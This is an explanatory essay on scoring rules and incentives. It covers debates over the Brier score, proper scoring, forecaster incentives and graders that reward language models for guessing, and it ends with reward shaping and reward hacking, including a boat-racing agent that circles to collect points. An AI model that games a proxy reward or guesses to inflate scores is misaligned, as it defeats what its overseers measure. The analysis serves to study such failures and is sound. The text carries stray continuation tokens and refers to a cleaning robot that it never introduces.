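An obvious reply to Fallis and Lewis is that the physicist was unlucky. Greaves and Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalizing gives the best expected score under any strictly proper rule, and nobody in this dispute denies it. Lewis and colleagues answer that this reply makes learning the result a mishap, which they find a very strange description of one of the most famous experiments in physics. Lewis and Fallis add that whether she updated reasonably, given what she knew, is a separate question from whether her beliefs got closer to the truth, which someone who knew the truth could judge. They argue that a measure of accuracy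 has to be right about the second question too. Dunn rejects their conclusion but agrees on this point.

The case also differs from ordinary bad luck with evidence. Someone who suspects that a fair coin is biased might toss five heads in a row, which favours the false hypothesis over the true one. The Michelson-Morley result didn't favour a dragged ether over no ether, since both predicted it equally well. If the physicist was unlucky, it was because she started out thinking that the true hypothesis, no ether, was twelve times less likely than a dragged ether.

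### How common are these cases?

With three hypotheses, Lewis and colleagues derive an inequality that picks out every set of starting credences for which the score gets worse. It can be simplified. Let e be the credence in the eliminated hypothesis, and let t be the credence in the truth afterwards. The score gets worse exactly when t is below 1/2 and

e < (1 − t)(1 − 2t)/(1 − t + t²).

The score gets worse only if the truth starts out less credible than the false hypothesis that survives, and the starting credence in the eliminated hypothesis, e, is below a certain limit. In the Michelson-Morley case the limit is 0.84, and e was 0.48. Cases where the score gets worse fill about 32% of the space of possible starting credences. That doesn't mean 32% of real experiments are like this, because scientists' credences aren't spread evenly over that space.

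One example falls outside the region. In the early 1600s, William Harvey's work on circulation ruled out the theory that the liver continuously produces blood, but it didn't distinguish between the theories that the liver has a role in digestion and that it is the seat of the emotions. For someone who had found all three equally likely, the score improves from 0.67 to 0.50. Two other examples fall inside the region. Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in water favoured Huygens's waves over Newton's particles, though light is really made of photons, and the score worsens from 1.54 to 1.81. Ignaz Semmelweis showed that hand-washing prevented childbed fever, which discredited the theory of bad air in favour of his own theory of "cadaveric particles", though the real cause was microbes. The score worsens from 1.66 to 1.81.

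In every example so far where the score rises, the scientist ends up more than 90% sure of something false. To show that this isn't essential, Lewis and colleagues consider a scientist in 1999 who has a credence of 0.45 that autism has environmental causes other than the MMR vaccine (true), 0.50 that it has no environmental causes, and 0.05 that the vaccine is a cause. Studies then rule out the vaccine. They report that the score rises from 0.555 to 0.562, but they rounded the final credences to 0.47 and 0.53. With the exact values, the score improves slightly, to 0.554. The example works if the starting credences are changed to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, because the score then rises from 0.665 to 0.670.

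Another example has eleven hypotheses, and no false hypothesis ends up with a credence much above 0.1. The example still holds when calculated exactly, but the score rises only from 0.90905 to 0.90907.

Small rises in the Brier score can add up over a long inquiry. Lewis and Fallis imagine someone who starts with a third as much credence in the truth as in each of its rivals, and who then eliminates the rivals one at a time. With n rivals left, the score is 9n(n + 1)/(3n + 1)². If there are ten rivals, the score starts at 1.03 and gets worse with every elimination until it reaches 1.125, when one rival is left. It drops to 0 when the last rival is eliminated, so an inquirer who never gets that far only sees the score get worse.

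### Which rules escape?

The logarithmic rule and the spherical rule, another strictly proper rule, each come in two versions. Only the *simple* version of each always gives a better score when a false hypothesis is ruled out, provided that the true hypothesis had some credence to begin with. The simple versions apply to a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. The simple logarithmic rule is ordinary log loss. The simple spherical rule divides the credence in the true hypothesis by the square root of the sum of all the squared credences, then subtracts the result from one.

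The *symmetric* versions score every proposition separately and add the results. A credence of 0.9 in a truth scores the same as a credence of 0.1 in a falsehood. The symmetric logarithmic rule adds −ln c for a true proposition with credence c and −ln(1 − c) for a false one. Under both this rule and the symmetric spherical rule, a score can get worse when someone rules out a falsehood, as it can under the Brier score. The table applies all five rules to the physicist of 1887, using exact credences.

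| Rule | Before | After | Can an elimination make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logarithmic | 3.22 | 2.56 | No |
| Simple spherical | 0.941 | 0.917 | No |
| Brier | 1.38 | 1.70 | Yes |
| Symmetric logarithmic | 4.53 | 5.13 | Yes |
| Symmetric spherical | 1.49 | 1.83 | Yes |

Scoring rules don't all fail in the same cases. In Dunn's version of the 2016 example, the symmetric logarithmic score improves while the Brier score gets worse. If the starting credences are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 instead, both scores get worse.

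Accuracy-firsters can't simply switch to the simple rules. To derive probabilism, they need a measure that also covers statements such as "Tom or Dick did it", several of which can be true at once, and the simple rules don't apply to these. Lewis and Fallis prove that the problem affects every continuous, symmetric, strictly proper rule that adds up scores for separate propositions. Their proof begins with someone who has no credence in the truth and is evenly divided between two falsehoods. Strict propriety and symmetry imply that two credences of 1/2 in falsehoods have a lower total penalty than one credence of 1 and one of 0 (0.5 versus 1 under the Brier score). So if this person eliminates one falsehood and becomes certain of the other, the score gets worse. Because the rule is continuous, the score also gets worse if the truth had a tiny positive credence at the start, which is the kind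 of elimination case that Fallis and Lewis object to.

They conclude that no measure yet proposed can support both probabilism and conditionalization. An asymmetric one might, but they don't know of any.

### Some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others

Dunn rejects the first premise. Suppose statements A, B and C are all true. Someone has a credence of 0.8 that A is false and the other two are true, and 0.19 that A is true and the other two are false. The remaining 0.01 is divided equally among the other three combinations in which A is true, including the correct one. She then learns that A is true. Her credence in A rises from 0.2 to 1, but her credences in B and C both fall from about 0.81 to 0.03. Dunn calls this a bad trade, even though the person has eliminated a false hypothesis and learned nothing else.

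The simple logarithmic score improves in this case, so Dunn counts the case against that rule. The Brier score gets worse, as he thinks it should, but only by accident. If A and C were true and B false, the Brier score would change by the same amount, even though learning A would then move her towards the truth on two of the three statements. To fix this, he proposes scoring all the propositions separately and giving more weight to the ones that matter most, usually basic statements such as A, B and C. The score remains strictly proper if every proposition has a positive weight.

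Lewis and colleagues tested this remedy on their own examples. It works for Semmelweis, whose theory was wrong about microbes but right that doctors carried the disease on their hands. With all the weight on those two questions, the score improves from 3.26 to 1.96. It doesn't work for Foucault, because Newton's and Huygens's theories were each half right about photons, and the weighted score still gets worse, from 1.31 to 1.90. They think it can't be applied to Michelson and Morley, because if there is no ether, the question of whether the Earth drags it doesn't arise. It doesn't help in the murder case either, because "Dick did it" is no closer to the truth than "Harry did it". Dunn's example shows that the first premise needs a restriction, but most of the counterexamples still hold under it.

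### Is it worse to be sure of one falsehood?

For the cases that remain, Dunn argues the Brier score is right. The physicist of 1887 began by dividing her credence between two false theories and ended 92% sure of one of them. Dunn thinks overcommitting to a single falsehood is a real loss of accuracy that can outweigh a small gain in credence in the truth.

Schoenfield's *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (2022) gives a practical reason to care about this. Suppose someone offers the physicist a ticket that pays $1 if a certain hypothesis is true, at a random price between $0 and $1, and she buys it whenever the price is below her credence. If the hypothesis is false and her credence in it is x, she loses x²/2 on average. Two credences of 0.48 in falsehoods therefore cost her 23 cents in total, while a single credence of 0.92 costs her about 43 cents. The profit she misses by not buying tickets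 on the truth, calculated the same way, falls only from 46 cents to 43. Her total expected loss on the three tickets therefore rises from 69 cents to 85, and each total is half her Brier score. If she had to bet on these hypotheses at random prices, the experiment would have left her worse off.

Lewis and Fallis grant that an uneven spread of credence over falsehoods is a flaw, but they object to how heavily the Brier score weighs it. In their view, a shift from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to about (0.002, 0.998, 0) is an improvement when the first hypothesis is true, because credence in the truth and in one falsehood has grown by the same factor and the other falsehood has been eliminated. They accept an awkward consequence of this position. If someone gives the truth no credence, moving from an even split between two falsehoods to certainty in one of them can't count as a loss. Dunn finds it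 plausible that certainty is worse, and many readers will agree.

The sizes of the rises also favour Dunn. The score worsens by between 0.15 and 0.32 in the three historical cases that end with near-certainty in a falsehood, but by 0.005 or less where nobody ends up overconfident, as in the repaired vaccine case and the one with eleven hypotheses. Someone who insists that every elimination is progress will still call these small rises mistakes, but they are a much weaker objection to the Brier score than the objection that it implies Michelson and Morley set physics back.

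### What does it mean for evidence to favour the truth?

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, accepts that beliefs should improve when evidence favours the truth over every falsehood, but disputes how Fallis and Lewis measure favouring. They divide the new credence by the old one. On that measure, the 1887 experiment was neutral between the truth, no ether, and a dragged ether, because it multiplied both credences by 1.92. Park considers subtracting the old credence from the new one instead. The credence in no ether rose by 0.04 and the credence in a dragged ether by 0.44, so the evidence favoured a falsehood on this measure, and the principle doesn't imply that the physicist's beliefs improved.

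The Brier score always satisfies the principle on this second reading. When credences change, the improvement in the score is equal to

(d − average change, weighted by the new credences) + (d − average change, weighted by the old credences),

where d is the change in the credence in the truth. If no other credence rises by more than d, neither bracket can be negative. Both logarithmic rules satisfy the principle as well, and both spherical rules violate it. So the simple spherical rule passes on Fallis and Lewis's reading and fails on Park's, while the Brier score does the reverse.

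Park supports his reading with an example about a card drawn from a shuffled pack. You hold a ticket for a lottery that will go ahead only if the card is a heart. The card is a heart and your ticket will win, but you learn only that the card isn't black. If the ticket had a one in two chance of winning, your Brier score improves from 1.09 to 0.88, but if it had a one in a hundred chance, your score gets worse, from 1.37 to 1.49. Park thinks this is correct, because "a heart, and my ticket wins" is a much more specific claim than "a diamond", and the same evidence supports a more specific claim less.

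This reading has a problem too. When someone conditionalizes, she always adds more credence, in absolute terms, to whichever surviving hypothesis she already found more likely. On the subtraction reading, then, ruling out one suspect always favours the leading suspect among the rest, whatever the evidence was. That fairly describes how her beliefs change, but it seems wrong to say that the evidence itself favours that suspect. Park also offers a weaker principle that every strictly proper rule satisfies. It applies to an elimination only if all the surviving hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, as in Harvey's case, and Fallis and Lewis had no counterexample of that kind.

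### A measure and an incentive

Fallis and Lewis attack the pointwise claim that whenever a person's beliefs improve, their Brier score improves too. One case is enough to refute this claim, if we agree that the beliefs in that case improved. The claim that the Brier score encourages honesty is about expected scores, so the physicist's bad result doesn't refute it. Suppose someone pays her according to her Brier score, and she has just read Michelson and Morley's paper. Her expected score is 0.14 if she reports her new credences and 0.57 if she pretends not to have read the paper and repeats her old ones. She therefore has good reason to report what she learned, although the old report would in fact have scored better.

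Conversely, a score can be strictly proper without being a good measure of overall accuracy. Lewis and Fallis describe a version of the Brier score that gives full weight to the proposition that squirrels eat nuts and a millionth of that weight to everything else. It is strictly proper, so people get the best expected score by reporting their actual beliefs, but nobody would use it to measure how accurate those beliefs are in general.

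A rule whose score always improves when someone eliminates a falsehood doesn't necessarily encourage honesty either. If the penalty is one minus the credence in the truth, every elimination lowers it, including the one in 1887. But the physicist, who is now 92% sure of a dragged ether, expects a penalty of 0.14 if she reports that credence and 0.08 if she claims to be certain.

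## What kind of single case proves that a scoring rule rewards misreporting?

The penalty that tempted the physicist to claim certainty was one minus her credence in the truth. For a yes/no event, that is the absolute gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which looks like a natural measure of error. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is

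0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

If she reports 100%, her penalty is 0 when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.30. This comparison alone proves that the rule is improper. It already averages over both outcomes, unlike the dry day, so further rainy or dry days could not overturn it.

The fault affects nearly every belief. With belief q and report p, the expected penalty is

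q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

which falls steadily as p rises if q is above one half, and rises steadily if q is below it. The best report is therefore always 100% or 0%, except at a belief of exactly 50%, where every report does equally well.

A scoring rule can be equivalent to absolute error without looking like it. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion for comparing statistical models that adds the variance of a forecast to the squared gap between its mean and the outcome, so it appears to penalise both error and vagueness. For a yes/no event forecast with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). The sum is then (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p if the event happens and p² + p(1 − p) = p if it doesn't, which is the absolute error in both cases.

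Gneiting and Raftery also show the effect of improper scores on real forecasts, using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest made 48 hours ahead in the first half of 2000. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model. The average of the five typically missed by about 1.55 times their spread, so honest forecasts needed to be wider than the spread suggested. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by different factors to find which gave the best average score. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores. It was 0.05 under the linear score, which rewards a forecast by the probability density it gave to the actual outcome, and 0.02 under a similar score that counts the probability within one millibar of the outcome. Both improper scores therefore favoured near-certainty in forecasts that were already overconfident.

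### One violated inequality

For any fixed report, the expected loss plotted against the forecaster's belief q is a straight line, because it averages two fixed losses with weights q and 1 − q. The expected loss from honest reporting is a curve, and the line for report p meets it at q = p. A rule is proper exactly when no line falls below the curve at any belief. Each line then touches the curve from above, so the curve is concave, like an arch.

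Conversely, any arch gives a proper rule. The two losses for report p are the heights of the tangent at p where q is 0 and 1. The rule is strictly proper if the arch has no straight stretches. For squared loss, the arch is q(1 − q), and the tangent at p runs from p² at q = 0 to (1 − p)² at q = 1.

Gneiting and Raftery credit this theorem to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) and give a rigorous version for any number of outcomes. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, state it compactly. Both papers write scores as rewards, which turns the arch upside down into a convex function G. The reward for report p when outcome i occurs is then

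G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′ᵢ(p),

where G(p) is the expected reward for honesty at belief p and G′(p) is the slope of G there, with one component for each outcome.

Under absolute error, an honest forecaster with belief q has an expected loss of 2q(1 − q), which forms an arch when plotted against q. The full two-term Brier score gives the same arch, so comparing only honest forecasters can't distinguish the two rules. The expected loss from always reporting 70% is a straight line that falls from 0.7 at a belief of 0% to 0.3 at a belief of 100%. Its slope is −0.4, but the arch's slope at 70% is −0.8, so the line crosses the arch there instead of being tangent to it. At a belief of 60%, the arch is at 0.48 and the line is at 0.46, so someone who believes 60% lowers their expected loss by 0.02 by reporting 70%.

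A counterexample like this is unlikely to be isolated. If the losses change continuously with the report, a misreport that has a lower expected loss than the truthful report at one belief also does so at every belief close enough to it.

The inequality has to use the score people will actually receive. Chen and Kash study a decision maker who asks an expert about several options and then picks one. Suppose a company asks for each marketing campaign's chance of success, runs the campaign with the highest reported chance, and applies squared loss to that forecast alone. The expert thinks the first campaign has a 60% chance and the second 10%. If she reports this, the company runs the first, and her expected loss is 0.24. If she says the first has no chance but still reports 10% for the second, the company runs the second, and her expected loss is 0.09. Squared loss is still strictly proper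 for any fixed event, but here she can lie to be scored on an event that is easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm found a scoring rule that fixes this case, and Chen and Kash rederive it. The expert earns 2p − p² if the chosen campaign succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the chance she reported for it. If she reports honestly and the company runs the first campaign, her expected reward is 0.36. If she steers the company to the second, it is at most 0.01. Damani and colleagues used the same formula, rearranged, as the reward for training a language model to state its confidence. Like the expert, the model can choose which event determines its score, because it chooses the answer.

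### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May, he had stated twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
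| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who hadn't studied the weather and never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Gilbert discredited the percentage with the example of a strategy, scored over all 2,803 forecasts. If he had instead picked one of the 23 tornadoes that Finley missed, he would have shown only that Finley made mistakes, which was already clear from Finley's own figures.

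The table also shows why the strategy scores higher. A tornado followed 28 of Finley's 100 warnings, so changing them all to "no tornado" would have lost him 28 correct forecasts and gained him 72. Under this measure, a warning raises the expected score only if a tornado is more likely than not. Yet a 28% chance was about 15 times the usual frequency, and presumably well worth knowing about.

The percentage correct doesn't reward anyone for misreporting a probability. Like the 0–1 loss described earlier, it is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecaster who reports 28% gets the same mark as one who reports 0%. It fails as an incentive because the Signal Corps wanted useful warnings, and it favours a forecaster who never gives one.

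Other critics soon proposed replacements. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free periods in which Finley had raised a false alarm, for a score of 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Never forecasting a tornado scores 0. With these totals, each correct warning adds 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so a warning raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado is above about 1.8%. Peirce's measure therefore favours many more warnings, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

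The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that gave Finley 0.142. According to Murphy, Doolittle himself showed that the measure gives a perfect score of 1 to someone whose every forecast is wrong, and this one strategy is again enough to show the fault.

A strictly proper score for probabilities requires no threshold. Suppose Finley had replaced each warning with 28% and every other forecast with 0.85%, the frequencies in his own table. His average squared loss would have been 0.0153, compared with 0.0182 for always reporting 0% (lower is better). These probabilities use hindsight, but so does always reporting the overall frequency of 1.8%, which gives a worse score of 0.0179.

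### Guessing and saying "I don't know"

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability s of being right, answering has an expected score of s and abstaining has a score of 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever s is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading encourages models to guess when they should admit uncertainty.

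Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Its expected score is 60 points if it abstains on those 40 and 64 if it guesses. On average, guessing gives the user 36 more false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

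s − (1 − s) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when s is above t. A threshold of one half means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3. In the example, a penalty of 1 reduces the expected score for guessing from 64 to 28 and leaves the score for abstaining at 60.

Individual results can still look unfair. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 30% sure of an answer might guess correctly and earn a point, while a more careful model abstains and earns nothing. But the expected score of that guess was 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. To show that the grader rewards guessing, a critic would have to find a confidence below 75% at which answering has a positive expected score, and no such confidence exists.

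The penalty makes abstention worthwhile, but the model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above one threshold. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number reveals more. The two methods are closely related through a theorem of Schervish, described by Gneiting and Raftery, that proper scores for yes/no events are, under mild conditions, weighted mixtures of tests at different thresholds. Squared loss weights all the thresholds equally.

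If we rescale the grader so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, a model with confidence c answers at every threshold t below c. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns c − c²/2 if it is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 2c − c² and −c², the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

The reward doesn't stop a model from guessing, because an honest answer has an expected reward of s², which is greater than 0 for any s above 0. But the reward does give the model a reason to label a guess as a guess, so that the user can decide whether to rely on it.

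### Scoring only the disasters

A proper rule can become improper if people apply it only to selected outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and the public checks her forecast only if it happens. Under squared loss, if she reports a probability p, her expected penalty is 0.05(1 − p)². This is about 0.045 if she honestly reports 5%, but zero if she reports 100%.

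Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official for failing to warn the public, though Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Even good methods give low probabilities for large earthquakes, so when one happens, an honest forecaster will usually have called it unlikely.

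The general result, which Lerch and colleagues take from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), covers any score that counts some outcomes more than others. If w(y) is the weight on outcome y and g(y) is its probability according to the forecaster, the best report is proportional to w(y)g(y). The reason is simple. Multiplying the score for an outcome by a weight changes the average just as multiplying the outcome's probability would, so a proper rule elicits the altered probabilities. For a yes/no event with belief q and a weight of w on the event and 1 on its absence, the best report is

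wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If a scoring rule gives disasters 10 times the weight of non-disasters, someone who believes the chance of disaster is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting 34%. If the rule scores only the disasters, the best report rises to 100%.

Lerch and colleagues' simulated extremist, who adds 2.5 to every ideal forecast, also gets the best score on extreme cases when the forecasts are full probability distributions. They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome at every possible threshold, so lower scores are better.

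| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All cases, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Always gives the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The last column shows a repaired rule that uses only thresholds at or above a chosen level but scores every case, including those where nothing extreme happened. The extremist is then penalized for all the false alarms, and the ideal forecaster scores best again. Another proper rule, the censored likelihood score, uses log loss when the outcome falls in the region of interest. Otherwise, it scores only the total probability that the forecast gave to outcomes outside that region.

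In this simulation, even the ideal forecaster could predict only a third of the variation in outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much more predictable, the ideal forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. The dilemma is therefore most serious in fields like seismology and economics, where even the best forecasts leave much uncertain.

The same reversal appeared in four models of the US economy, using quarterly data from 1985 to 2011. For growth in the current quarter, a model with changing volatility scored 0.292 over all quarters and a simpler model scored 0.330, where lower is better. In the worst tenth or so of quarters, the simpler model was slightly ahead, with 0.654 against 0.659. A proper score that emphasised low growth put the first model ahead again, with 0.052 against 0.062. Scoring only selected quarters also made all four models look better at predicting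 high inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

Weighted rules can't make up for a lack of extreme events. If no outcome in the sample reaches the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast placed above it, and the forecast that placed less there scores better. In one test, Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution prone to extreme values. As they raised the threshold, the weighted rules stopped detecting the better forecast, and two of the three increasingly favoured the one that underestimated the extremes. Those rules were still proper, but the sample contained almost no information about the extremes.

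### Contests and leaderboards

Forecasting platforms can create similar weights by accident. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined a score used by Good Judgment Open and related sites. The score averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days until a question closed. A forecast made in the first two weeks therefore made up the whole score if the question closed after two weeks, but only 2/52 of it if the question stayed open for a year.

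In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise it never happens, and the question stays open for the year. The early forecast has a weight of 1 if the event happens and 2/52 if it doesn't, so the formula above gives a best report of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

Reporting 74% instead of 10% lowers the expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026. The remedy is to weight each day by its share of the time the question was scheduled to stay open, even if it closes early.

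Even a proper score can lead forecasters to avoid difficult questions if they choose their own. Someone whose average squared loss is 0.09 expects to worsen it by forecasting any event with a chance between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the exact chance. Sempere and Lawsen also show that any report between 30% and 70% worsens that average whether or not the event happens. She still has no reason to lie about the events she does forecast.

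Prizes for the top places create a different problem, because a contestant who wants a prize isn't trying to get the best expected score. Suppose eleven people all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the lowest Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each can expect an eleventh of the prize. If one of them reports 71% instead, her expected Brier score gets very slightly worse. But she now wins the whole prize if the event happens, so her expected share rises from an eleventh to 70%.

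Sempere and Lawsen simulated a more realistic contest with five questions and 30 less accurate opponents. A forecaster who knew and reported the true distribution for every question finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to as much as 17.3%. They ran 5,000 simulated contests for each distortion and reported the best distortion, so the gains may be slightly exaggerated. The benefit of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably once the contest had about ten questions.

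Longer contests didn't always remove the problem, though. In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who took their answer closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly. Unskilled forecasters also reached the top five more often than the skilled, honest ones, because their scores varied more.

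Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. This preserves the incentives of a proper score exactly only if a contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with her score. If her chance rose more steeply near the top, gambling would again be worthwhile.

### How large is the gain?

One misreport that improves a forecaster's expected score proves that a rule is improper, but the gain may be too small to matter. The *skill score* is a common example. It measures how much a forecaster improves on a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery note that dividing a proper score by the reference's score generally makes it improper.

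With only one forecast, the gain from misreporting can be large. Suppose the reference forecast gives a 10% chance of rain and the forecaster believes the chance is 30%. The Brier skill score is 1 minus her squared loss divided by the reference's squared loss, so higher is better. The reference's loss is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't, so her own loss counts 81 times as much on a dry day. Her best report is about 0.5%, which has an expected skill score of 0.63, compared with −5.48 for reporting 30%. Over many independent forecasts, the reference's average loss hardly depends on any one outcome, so dividing by it is almost the same as dividing by a constant. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting then becomes negligible.

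The gain from misreporting under the flawed platform score also varies. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event that has a 25% chance of happening on each of several days. Pushing the honest forecasts towards 0% or 100% improves the expected score only from 0.193 to 0.182. In another example, the event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and can't happen later. Reporting 75% instead of 60% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150. Both gains are proportionally much smaller than the gain in the two-week example.

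It is harder to tell how much forecasters exploited the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen found that the consensus started suspiciously high on one question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, but they don't think anyone did this deliberately. The same kind of score had also helped decide a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Good Judgment, whose team won, told them that it had pointed out the flaw at the time and that other participants had voted against fixing it. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that exploiting the flaw could have given a team perhaps a 10% to 20% advantage. Good Judgment reported that its best forecasters had been 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team, so it would probably have won under a proper rule too.

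## Does one wrongly rewarded action make a reward function exploitable?

A forecaster gets one score for each report, but a robot or a game-playing program may take thousands of actions in a single run and get a reward for each. The harm from one wrongly rewarded action therefore depends on how often a policy can take it.

A policy's expected return is the sum, over every situation s and every action a, of the reward for that action times the average number of times per run that the policy takes it there:

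J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

The visit counts F usually give later visits less weight. They are the only part of the formula that differs between policies.

Suppose a proxy is correct except that it gives one action 5 too much reward. A policy's proxy return is then its true return plus 5 for each time it takes that action. If a policy takes the action once in 200 runs, the error adds 0.025 to its average return. If another policy takes it ten times in every run, the error adds 50. When an optimiser switches from one policy to another, the gain in proxy return plus the loss in true return equals 5 times the increase in how often the action is taken per run. Training could therefore favour the second policy even if its true return were almost 50 lower. If the agent could take the action only once per run, no switch that raised the proxy return could lower the true return by as much as 5.

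### A bonus for entering a dead end

A reward that arrives only at the goal gives an agent little to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays

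γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later.

In a maze without discounting, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 100. The goal and a dead end are each one step from a junction. The designer gives the dead end a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0. A step into the dead end now has a reward of −1 + 5 = 4, which looks like a mistake, but the step back out has a reward of −1 − 5 = −6. From the junction, going straight to the goal gives a return of 99, and visiting the dead end first gives 4 − 6 + 99 = 97. Both returns are the same as they would be without the potentials.

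With discounting, the agent can't gain by staying in the dead end either. If γ is 0.9, entering it gives a bonus of 4.5 and each step of waiting there gives a penalty of 0.5. The discounted penalty for waiting forever is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, which cancels the bonus.

The potentials cancel this way along any path, so shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. Klassen (2016) points out that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as the best one, in lecture slides on the theorem titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

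The dead end is a problem for definitions of reward hacking that look at one action at a time. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), hacking occurs when there is some action in some situation whose proxy reward far exceeds its true reward. The dead-end bonus could meet that definition, though it gives no policy an advantage over another. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, has an even simpler example, a proxy that adds the same constant to the reward for every answer. It is wrong about every answer and still ranks them all correctly. (A constant is not so harmless when the agent controls the length of a run. In the maze, an extra 2 per step would turn the cost of 1 into a gain of 1, and the agent would do best never to reach the goal.)

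### Bicycles and boats

If a designer rewards progress but doesn't penalize retreat, the rewards no longer cancel when the agent moves forward and then back. In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal gives 100. Riding directly from the first position to the goal gives a total of 97.

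If the proxy adds 3 to the true reward for every step forward between positions, the direct ride has a proxy return of 106. But a step forward now gains 2 and a step back loses only 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. After k such detours, its true return is 97 − 2k and its proxy return is 106 + k, which has no upper limit. Subtracting a further 3 for each step back fixes the proxy, because each detour then lowers both returns by 2.

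In the undiscounted case, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe in every environment, though other kinds may be safe in a particular one. For example, if the bonus for a step forward were 1 instead of 3, each detour would earn a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 2, and the direct ride would remain the best policy.

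*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports this problem with a simulated bicycle. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats this as a failure of shaping, since the points for targets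 changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

No single reward in the boat race looks wrong, because a boat that races properly hits targets too. Someone who checked the rewards one at a time would probably object to the maze, which is harmless, and approve the boat race.

### Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues compare whole policies instead. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as happened with the cleaning robot.

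Whether such a pair exists depends on which policies we allow. Suppose the robot's true reward is still 1 for each clean room, but its proxy now counts the bedroom as well as the attic. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable, because the one room the proxy leaves out is worth no more than any room it counts.

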